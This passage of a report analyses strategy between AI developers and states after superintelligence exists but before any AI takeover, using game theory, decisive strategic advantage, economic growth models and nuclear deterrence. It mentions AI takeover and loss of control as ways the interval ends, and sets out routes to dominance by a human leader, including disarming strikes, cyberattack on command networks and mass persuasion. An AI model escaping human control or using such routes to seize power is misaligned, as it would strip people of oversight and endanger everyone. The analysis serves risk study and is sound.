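# Strategy between AI developers and states after superintelligence and before an AI takeover

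## Superintelligence under human control: the players and their choices

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but strategists already write about it much as an earlier generation wrote about the atomic bomb, because a company or state that had it alone might out-invent and outfight everyone else. Most of that writing concerns the race to build it. A narrower question is how companies and governments would deal with one another once one of them has it and people still direct it.

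Definitions of superintelligence differ little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) limits the comparison to economically relevant domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something weaker. Most contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, use the term for a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. The difference matters for strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it was the first to develop it.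 The paper's argument that the first developer would gain a sudden military advantage applies only to superintelligence.

### When the interval opens and closes

The interval begins when the first working system meets the definition of superintelligence and its operators can still set its tasks, restrict its access and switch it off. It ends when humans lose control of superintelligence or reach a lasting settlement among themselves. Its start doesn't depend on an announcement or on a rival discovering the system, so for a while the leader (the developer or state that has superintelligence first) may be the only party that knows. If the first superintelligence were outside human direction from the start, there would be no interval.

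The interval can end through loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman describe as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain what the system does. If operators regain control, the interval continues. A takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humans against the wishes of those who built them, ends it for good. The interval can also end in a lasting settlement, desirable or not, such as one state's permanent rule over the rest or a joint regime that holds. A laggard, meaning a rival developer or state that does not yet have superintelligence, does not end the interval merely by catching up, because the situation may be less settled when two rivals have superintelligence than when only one does.

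No one knows how long this would take. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Katzke and Futerman reason that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid leap, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. Laggards would have years to act if superintelligence were absorbed at the pace Mueller assumes for AGI, but they might have only months or weeks if a rival made the rapid leap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

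As of December 2026, the period between superintelligence and an AI takeover is still hypothetical, though companies discuss it as near. The leading laboratories hold stronger models than they release, and AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *People must remain in control of the future*, written by OpenAI's leaders and published on 30 November, looks "ahead to superintelligence" and proposes limits on how capable it should become relative to people.

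### Who the players are

If current trends hold, the leading developer will be a company. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) reminded a US Senate subcommittee that the government is not developing the technology. He asked what Washington would do if it learned from a company's announcement that the company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans.

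The host state is the state with legal authority over the developer. It commands police and armed forces, which the developer lacks, but it may not understand or control the system. Many models treat the developer and the host state as one player. The model by Roussel and colleagues, for example, has two states and no companies. This simplification is reasonable for studying whether a country races, but doubtful when a single firm holds the superintelligence. Mueller observes that Chinese leaders might doubt the US government's ability to control and use an AGI built by an American laboratory.

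Rival developers may be in the same country as the leader or abroad. Those in the same country compete with it for customers, staff and government favour, and Mueller does not rule out attacks by AI companies on their commercial rivals. Rival nuclear states can hurt the leader regardless of their own progress in AI. China has both nuclear weapons and frontier developers, while other rival nuclear states have the weapons but much less AI capability.

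Most of the world's governments have no frontier AI. Katzke and Futerman expect only well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip plants to be capable of a first superintelligence project. The excluded states still have a stake in the outcome. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public harm that falls on the developer and everyone else alike. Some excluded states also have something the leader needs. Taiwan, for example, is central to AI chip production.

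Eight moves cover most of what these players can do.

| Move | What it means during the interval | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Push on | Build a stronger system, or turn the existing one to weapons, industry or research | The leader; laggards trying to catch up |
| Pause | Stop adding capability | Any developer; a host state can order it |
| Hide | Conceal a system or what it can do | The leader and its host state; laggards with progress to protect |
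| Disclose | Reveal the system, wholly or in part | The same players |
| Steal | Copy the model or the methods behind it | Rival developers and states |
| Attack | Damage a rival's AI, forces or infrastructure | Any state with the means; the leader too |
| Bargain | Trade restraint, access or protection | Everyone |
| Submit | Accept another player's terms | Laggards and states without frontier AI; a developer facing its host state |

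Some of these moves have different effects once superintelligence exists, and pausing is the clearest case. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would like the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If every developer paused today, nobody would have superintelligence. If they paused after one developer had built it, that developer would still have it and the laggards would still lack it, so the pause would be a much less equal bargain.

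Theft also becomes more attractive. A thief would want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Katzke and Futerman warn that stolen weights could let a rival close a gap at minimal cost, and they recall that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They are concerned with theft during the race. After invention, a thief would get the finished system, though the computing power available to run it would limit its value. Mueller sketches a related option for China, a "fast follower" strategy of letting the Americans reach AGI first, taking what it can through espionage, and trying to put the technology to better use.

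Attack also covers a wide range of actions. Mueller lists laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves as possible targets, along with the people who work on them. The methods range from missile strikes and assassination to sabotage that the victim might never trace.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and two small games

Game theory is one way to compare such choices. It assigns each player a number for every outcome, called a payoff, which is higher the more the player prefers that outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

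The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. Put two states in place of the suspects, let each choose between holding back from superintelligence and racing for it, and the payoffs might look like this, with A's number first:

| | B holds back | B races |
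|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The numbers are illustrative. The dilemma arises whenever each side prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, mutual restraint to a mutual race, and a mutual race to holding back alone.

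Change the order slightly and the game changes a good deal. In the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which its author revised in 2025, gives these payoffs, relabelled here for the two states:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
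| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. A does best to hold back if it is sure that B will, and to race if it expects B to race. Doubt about the other side can therefore lead both to race, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each is tempted to race even when it is sure the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which even the likely winner should prefer that nobody race, because racing invites war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Whether that is encouraging depends on how much trust restraint requires, which in turn depends on the payoffs. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. In the table above, holding back is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3 regardless, so A does better by holding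 back only if it is more than 75 percent confident that B will too. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side left behind gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) Holding back is then worth 10*q* and racing 1 + *q*, so A needs only about 11 percent confidence.

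They add that their argument holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. Mutual restraint does remain an equilibrium, but the weaker the preference, the closer to certain states must be of each other's restraint to reach it.

Both tables also assume that the players face each other only once. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish a broken promise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the probability of another round the "shadow of the future". Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. If the probability of a further round is always *p*, steady restraint yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Racing at once yields 4 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint does at least as well as racing when *p* is at least one third.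 If both states know which round will be the last, standard theory predicts that cooperation unravels. Neither has a reason to hold back in the final round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The encyclopedia's discussion is directly relevant to the interval, although it is not about AI. A laggard may suspect that the leader will soon be strong enough to ignore any punishment. The laggard will then think *p* is small, even if the two governments have dealt with each other for decades, and promises that were credible between equals will lose much of their value.

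### Preventive and preemptive attack

The AI literature confuses two kinds of first strike. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates them by motive. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes that its adversary is about to attack and that striking first is better than being struck. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack responds to a more distant danger. The attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 for that reason. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence, but usually not prevention.

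By this standard, the strikes on unfinished superintelligence projects that Katzke and Futerman call preemptive are preventive, because the attacker fears what the project will become, even if no assault is imminent. During the interval, either side could have either motive. A laggard might strike before the leader turned its system into weapons, or because it believed an attack was already on the way. Mueller notes that prevention could also appeal to a state that has AGI and wants to preserve its advantage. This is one of the few places in the literature where the attacker is the side that is ahead.

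### What invention changes

Once superintelligence exists, the players stop competing over who will be first and start competing over how the lead is used and whether it lasts. Most formal models cover only the race to be first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose to race or pause, and the game ends in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. The model reduces everything a winner might do to a loser to one number, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (being first brings no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). This simplification is sensible for studying whether to race, but it is wrong for the interval between superintelligence and an AI takeover, because the players would then be fighting or bargaining over how large that advantage is.

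In the same model, moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational. Once a system exists, that reason for caution also disappears for anyone who knows about it. The leader could still lose control of the system, so that reason for caution remains.

Proposals for deterrence tend to cover only the period before superintelligence is finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that no one builds superintelligence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Katzke and Futerman place the attacks they fear before completion almost by definition. They reason that if rivals could still deter the owner of a finished superintelligence, it would not have conferred a decisive military advantage. This leaves out a leader whose advantage is real but not yet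 usable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, but even fast innovation takes time, because somebody has to build and test the weapons. Until then, a leader could own the most capable system in the world and still be open to attack with its rivals' existing weapons.

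## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". A leader that rivals can still attack with existing weapons may not have one. Whether a project would use such an advantage is a separate question, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading guide to the chapter, treats it separately. Using the advantage would mean creating what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The distinction matters to a rival that is behind, because a leader that could dominate the world but has so far declined to may behave for months exactly like one that couldn't.

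### Advantages that fall short

Having the best model is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) lists many things a country can lead in, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and energy, and notes that different countries may lead in different ones. Bauschard judges an advantage by whether it defeats the other side's countermeasures, works at scale and outlasts the next model release. Grace notes that an AI could be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties might control its copies.

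A first-mover advantage can also fade. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models it as a temporary head start in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. The head start becomes a "decisive economic advantage" only if economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can't feasibly restore the balance. Sytsma distinguishes this from domination, since a much richer state may still be unable to coerce a poorer one.

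Military superiority can fall short in the same way. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures by the much stronger side. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. He concedes that outsiders have little to gain there, so the case is better evidence of what they are willing to do than of what they could do. In his view, a state that could beat all its rivals in a war only with sizable losses would still lack a decisive advantage.

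Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* changes Bostrom's definition in two ways. The actor need only be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, because that eventually leads to domination. It must also plausibly have the political will to do so. An engineered disease that could kill 99 percent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it would not give one to a democracy that would never release it.

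A definition that includes political will helps predict what a leader will do. It is less useful for predicting how rivals will respond, because a change of government or a crisis can quickly alter a leader's will, and cautious rivals plan for what the leader could do. Bostrom's definition, which covers only capacity, is therefore better for the interval.

### Three test cases

If the leader is six months ahead in software and level with its rivals in everything else, the size of its advantage depends on how fast software improves. Sytsma cites estimates that recent progress in AI software has doubled effective computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could cut this to one or two months. A six-month lead would then give the leader twice its rivals' effective computing power at the old pace, and 8 to 64 times as much at the new one. For a similar reason, Bostrom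 thought that a project slightly behind in time could be far behind in ability.

By the figures Sytsma collects, a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. A six-month lead would be over before the leader could finish any large facility it had not already begun. Such a lead would be decisive only if the leader could use software alone to stop its rivals from catching up.

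A leader could have the best system in the world but too few chips to run it widely. In Sytsma's model, when capital adjusts quickly and costs the same everywhere, a bloc's income per head is proportional to the quality of its technology multiplied by its effective workforce, human and artificial together. A leader with technology four times as productive as its rival's and an effective workforce a quarter as large would only match its rival's income per head. It might still make discoveries that nobody else could, but it would need other people's factories to use many of them.

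The last case is an employee who controls the system for a few hours. Pimpale asks whether that is long enough to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a military coup that held the system for a few days would be more likely to succeed. A few hours is too short to build an army, so the employee would need a method that requires almost no equipment, works before colleagues regain control and can't be undone afterwards. Secrecy would also matter. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work as public threats, usually held by states, from those that others could neutralise if they knew about them. The employee would probably have only the second kind, which is useless as a threat and has an effect only if used.

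### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Pimpale's questions apply to any proposed route to dominance: what material precursors it requires, how long the actor must control the system before the route works (the breakout time), who could take it, and what would counter it. Economic growth requires the most precursors and takes the longest. It also requires no aggression, which is why the research organisation Forethought examines it in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper assumes that AGI has already automated both mental and physical work, so its argument applies to the interval.

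The table compares two economies that start at the same size. The leader's doubles every year, about the rate Forethought expects for physical capital after AGI. The laggard's doubles every twenty years, or grows about 3.5 percent a year. After *t* years, the leader's economy is 2^*t* / 2^(*t*/20) = 2^(0.95*t*) times the size of the laggard's. The last two columns show what happens if the laggard acquires the leader's methods after two years and then also doubles every year.

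| Years | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Ratio | Laggard's output with catch-up | Ratio with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.9 | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.11 | 7.2 | 2.14 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.19 | 26.9 | 8.57 | 3.7 |

Without catch-up, the leader is 27 times as large after five years, but with catch-up the ratio levels off at 3.7. A 3.7-fold gap is large, though smaller than many between countries today, and its size depends almost entirely on how long the leader keeps its methods to itself.

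The ratio stays fixed only because both economies then grow at the same constant rate. Forethought expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. In its simplest equation, output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then *k* times current output, so an economy 3.7 times as large has 3.7 times the growth rate, and the smaller one falls further behind even with identical technology. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can describe growth only for a limited period.

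Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output and would fall behind the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely among themselves. Forethought concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much together, and Forethought thinks AI could give the United States that much alone. Cutting off the rest of the world would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but a leader whose economy doubled every year could recover quickly.

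Forethought takes diffusion more seriously. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training techniques, and rivals can buy robots and reverse-engineer them. Any one country also has only a minority of the world's workers and factories. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better machines in German plants, in which case Germany would have the machines. To prevent this, the United States would have to forbid its companies from making many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion.

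A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that it would be easier to keep technology from spreading once AIs replace human researchers, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter expects that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. That condition is demanding, because the process would take years and everyone could see it. Technology can also spread slowly without secrecy. Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*.

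A company would find it harder. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time, but if it doubled once a year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought considers success unlikely. According to a later note to the essay, it is more plausible if AI software improves rapidly first.

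Sytsma tested the wider question with 4,000 simulated 20-year contests between two economic blocs. The leader began with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap tended to close. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was technically self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer, which is hardly a decisive advantage.

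Those shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the inputs Sytsma assumed. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI sped up its own further improvement enough to make a technology lead self-reinforcing. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five eighths of all runs had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption. The timing may be more informative. Even with this kind of intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear.

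The laggard's possible responses include theft, a rival trading bloc and restrictions on the leader's hardware. In Sytsma's model, the laggard began a medium-strength package of restrictions once the leader was five times as rich. The package prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 67.5 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of cases with one.

### Weapons, cyberattack and persuasion

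A decisive advantage based on new weapons would require a smaller share of the world's economy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to fit a century of military advances into less than a decade, with drone swarms, robot armies and new weapons of mass destruction. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of ordinary military progress. A five-year lead rarely lets one great power dominate another, but a leader that stayed ahead for several years at the faster pace would be far more dangerous.

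The inputs vary with the weapon. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an engineered disease needs a laboratory, and a drone swarm needs factories and parts. Pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be ones that people already foresee and would otherwise have built within 20 to 50 years, and expects a leader worried about being overtaken to use the first one that works. If so, laggards can prepare defences against specific weapons in advance. They can also disperse their forces, and some could threaten nuclear retaliation if their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

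Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon requires only a computer, so cyberattack is open to a leader with few factories and perhaps to a rogue employee. Aschenbrenner expected hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's military. The attack might take hours, although getting into isolated military networks could take far longer. Keeping the victim's systems disabled would be harder still, because defenders can disconnect machines, restore backups, return to manual control and repair the weaknesses each attack exposes. Cyber superiority would be decisive if the leader could repeat such attacks indefinitely, or if a brief paralysis gave it time to do something permanent.

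Mass persuasion also needs little hardware, but it needs an audience. A leader might use popular platforms or concentrate on a few officials. There is no good basis for estimating how long this would take, since an official might be persuaded in a week, while a hostile population might never be. Governments could block foreign systems, confirm important messages in person and use their own AI to expose manipulation, but they would have trouble doing any of this if they had not noticed the campaign.

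In the discussion under Grace's guide, readers argued over whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires were a precedent for a small group with a decisive advantage. A few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions, but critics replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels contributed heavily to the victories. One reader answered that a superintelligence could find allies too. For the period between superintelligence and an AI takeover, the local factions may be the useful part of the comparison, because a leader able to recruit its rivals' domestic opponents would need fewer soldiers of its own.

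### Turning capability into power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how an advantage in AI becomes national power. It deals with AGI, not superintelligence. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically give either the United States or China dominance. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS thinks turning AGI into national power could sometimes prove unworkable.

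The think tank proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow

The framework therefore allows for a leader that loses power through its own system. CNAS also divides the future into four phases. In the first, both states pursue AGI; in the second, one is close to it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. If we substitute superintelligence for AGI, the interval this report covers would begin in the third phase and could continue into the fourth. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology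 if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a lead can be eroded.

A superintelligence would more easily pass the test of doing valuable tasks than AGI would. But it would still have to be worth the scarce computing power it used, and somebody would still have to put it to work. A laggard may have strengths in deployment. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. Years of fitting weaker AI into factories would be good preparation for the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller sketches.

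Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take theirs.

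Organisational problems cause further delay. Pimpale reports the criticism that a new weapon may not work in the field as designed, and that armed forces may struggle to integrate it. Rivals also adapt while the leader trains its troops and fixes the weapon's faults.

Superintelligence could shorten these delays too, by designing the factory as well as the weapon, finding faults in simulation and planning the training. How much time this saves depends on how much of each delay consists of thinking. Suppose a chip plant takes four years, one of planning and three of construction. If superintelligence makes the planning instantaneous, the plant still takes three years. To finish sooner, the leader would have to speed up construction, perhaps with robots, which would have to be built first.

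Robots could build more robots, and later factories might go up much faster than the first. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has studied how fast such growth could be and discussed it in a podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. The reply is therefore strongest for software and planning, and weakest for the first round of building, when the leader would still depend on its existing factories, power stations and armed forces.

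## Whether nuclear retaliation still protects the weaker side

A new leader would depend on factories and power stations that lie within range of its rivals' nuclear missiles. Whether a laggard could protect itself by threatening those sites depends on its second-strike capability, meaning whether it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The number of warheads it owns matters less than the number that would survive. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also put missiles on lorries that move between hiding places.

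Nuclear weapons help a weak state because it can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without winning a battle, even while it is losing the war. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, that an army in earlier wars usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it. In the First World War, for example, Germany could not coerce French civilians without first beating the Allied troops in its way.

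Schelling argued that nuclear weapons protect the weaker side only if a surprise attack can't destroy them before it fires them. Otherwise the two sides are like gunfighters, who can each kill the other, though usually only the slower one dies. The weapons' efficiency would then be a reason to start the war.

### An auction in risk

The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as his example in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. The country has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Without nuclear weapons, it would be helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it, but its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. An American lead of thousands of warheads has not made the Kim family give up its weapons programme. Few pairs of enemies are so unequal, though the North's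 conventional missiles, which can reach Seoul, may also help deter an attack.

Fearon compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by taking risks. Even a state that has lost on the battlefield can raise the chance of nuclear war or do limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to risk more tends to get its way. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on what each side has at stake as on its strength.

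One side can put pressure on the other by risking a disaster that would fall on both. Schelling (1980), in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, gives the example of two people in a rowing boat, one of whom wants the other to row. The other won't believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but may well row if the first starts rocking the boat, because the danger is then real. Governments do something similar when they send troops into a disputed city, because neither side can be sure of controlling what follows. If a laggard's actions create a 1 percent chance of all-out war each week, the accumulated risk to both sides is about 10 percent after ten weeks and 23 percent after six months.

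Higher intelligence might not help the leader much in such a contest. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war, said in a KBIA radio interview, *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), that in Schelling's theory the more rational side does not necessarily win. Geist worries that machines will bargain more ruthlessly than people, and he worries less about their being cleverer.

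The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only what a laggard would risk its cities to keep, such as its territory or its government. A leader could still take its markets, outspend it everywhere else and perhaps seize land that the laggard valued less. Most laggards also have no nuclear weapons, so they would need a nuclear ally willing to risk nuclear war on their behalf.

### What escaping retaliation would require

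Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current models to systems that vastly exceed human ability, so he means his argument to cover the period between superintelligence and an AI takeover. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, he argues, the leader in AI would have to either destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming first strike, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", or build a defence that stops nearly everything the rival launches.

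A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people as well as software would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A superintelligence could test the parts and simulate the rest, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's forces, and the rival keeps the important facts secret. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

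Missile defence has the same problem. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said a defender may have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under 30 minutes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in the same interview that one American plan would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

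The rival would also respond, often cheaply. It could build decoys, choose routes and hiding places at random, and isolate its command computers from outside networks. Random choices help against any intelligence, however high, because they have no pattern to discover. Weisiger (2025) similarly argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that adversaries in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time.

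If missile defences became too good, a state could deliver weapons by sea or place them near their targets in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no hostile navy could follow.

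Fearon allows one exception, where one side gets targeted mind control before the other. He also complains that sensible policy discussion becomes impossible if people can credit AI with any power that physics permits. That is fair as a rule for debate, but nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent, and the weaker side cannot plan as though every unforeseen invention will be harmless.

### Whether more intelligence can find everything

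Geist goes further than Fearon and argues that part of the search problem is computationally intractable. That part is sensor fusion, the combining of reports from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Herbert Lin (2025) gives two reasons. First, the reports may be false, so an analyst needs a theory of which ones to distrust, but any evidence for that theory could also be false. Second, new data rule out some possible pictures of the battlefield but also make the calculation longer, and in the hardest cases the computation needed grows faster than any realistic supply of computers.

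Lin notes two limits to the argument. The mathematical result covers the worst case, and a commander may face easier ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less computing. Both limits matter when the searcher is a superintelligence, which might be very good at finding shortcuts. But the owners of submarines and launchers would be trying to create the worst case, perhaps with AI of their own, rather than hiding them at random.

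The argument about false reports seems stronger than the one about computing time. In the interview with KBIA, Geist said that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge. A leader could use its superintelligence to gather more knowledge, for example through espionage, but would still have to decide which new reports to believe. Lin adds that the defender has an advantage. It knows its own forces and can test a decoy against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which decoys it will meet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go as far as Geist in calling the problems intractable, though he agreed that they were very hard.

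### The arithmetic of hidden launchers

Even a very effective strike may fail to destroy all of a laggard's launchers. If the laggard has *N* hidden launchers and the leader destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of destroying them all is *q*^*N*.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
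| 95 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the leader would need to succeed against each one 99.95 percent of the time. One surviving launcher could be enough to deter the leader. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives and doesn't consider combining the two. A laggard might have 300 missiles, each carrying one warhead. If the leader destroys each missile with 95 percent probability and its defences stop 80 percent of the rest, only three warheads get through on average, even though neither the strike nor the defence is close to perfect. The chance that no warhead gets through is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

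All these figures depend on the launchers failing independently, which they would not do if they shared a command system. If every launcher needs an order sent over the same network, one successful attack on the network could stop them all from firing. When *c* is the probability that this attack succeeds, the chance that nobody retaliates is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*N*. With 100 launchers, a 95 percent chance of stopping each one and a 50 percent chance of disabling the network, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6 percent to just over 50 percent. Building another hundred launchers would barely lower it, because they would depend on the same network.

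Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear retaliation, and also the hardest to assess. Fearon expects any loss of communications to be temporary, so the stronger side would still have to destroy the weaker side's weapons or overthrow its government before the network recovered. The stronger side would also struggle to test its methods. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a trial against the real network could look like the start of a war.

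States have prepared for the loss of their leaders. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Such arrangements restore some of the independence that a central network takes away, but they also raise the risk of a mistaken launch.

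Shared errors can hurt the attacker too. If its AI misunderstood one type of decoy, it might miss every launcher that the decoys protected.

### A lead too fast for the defender

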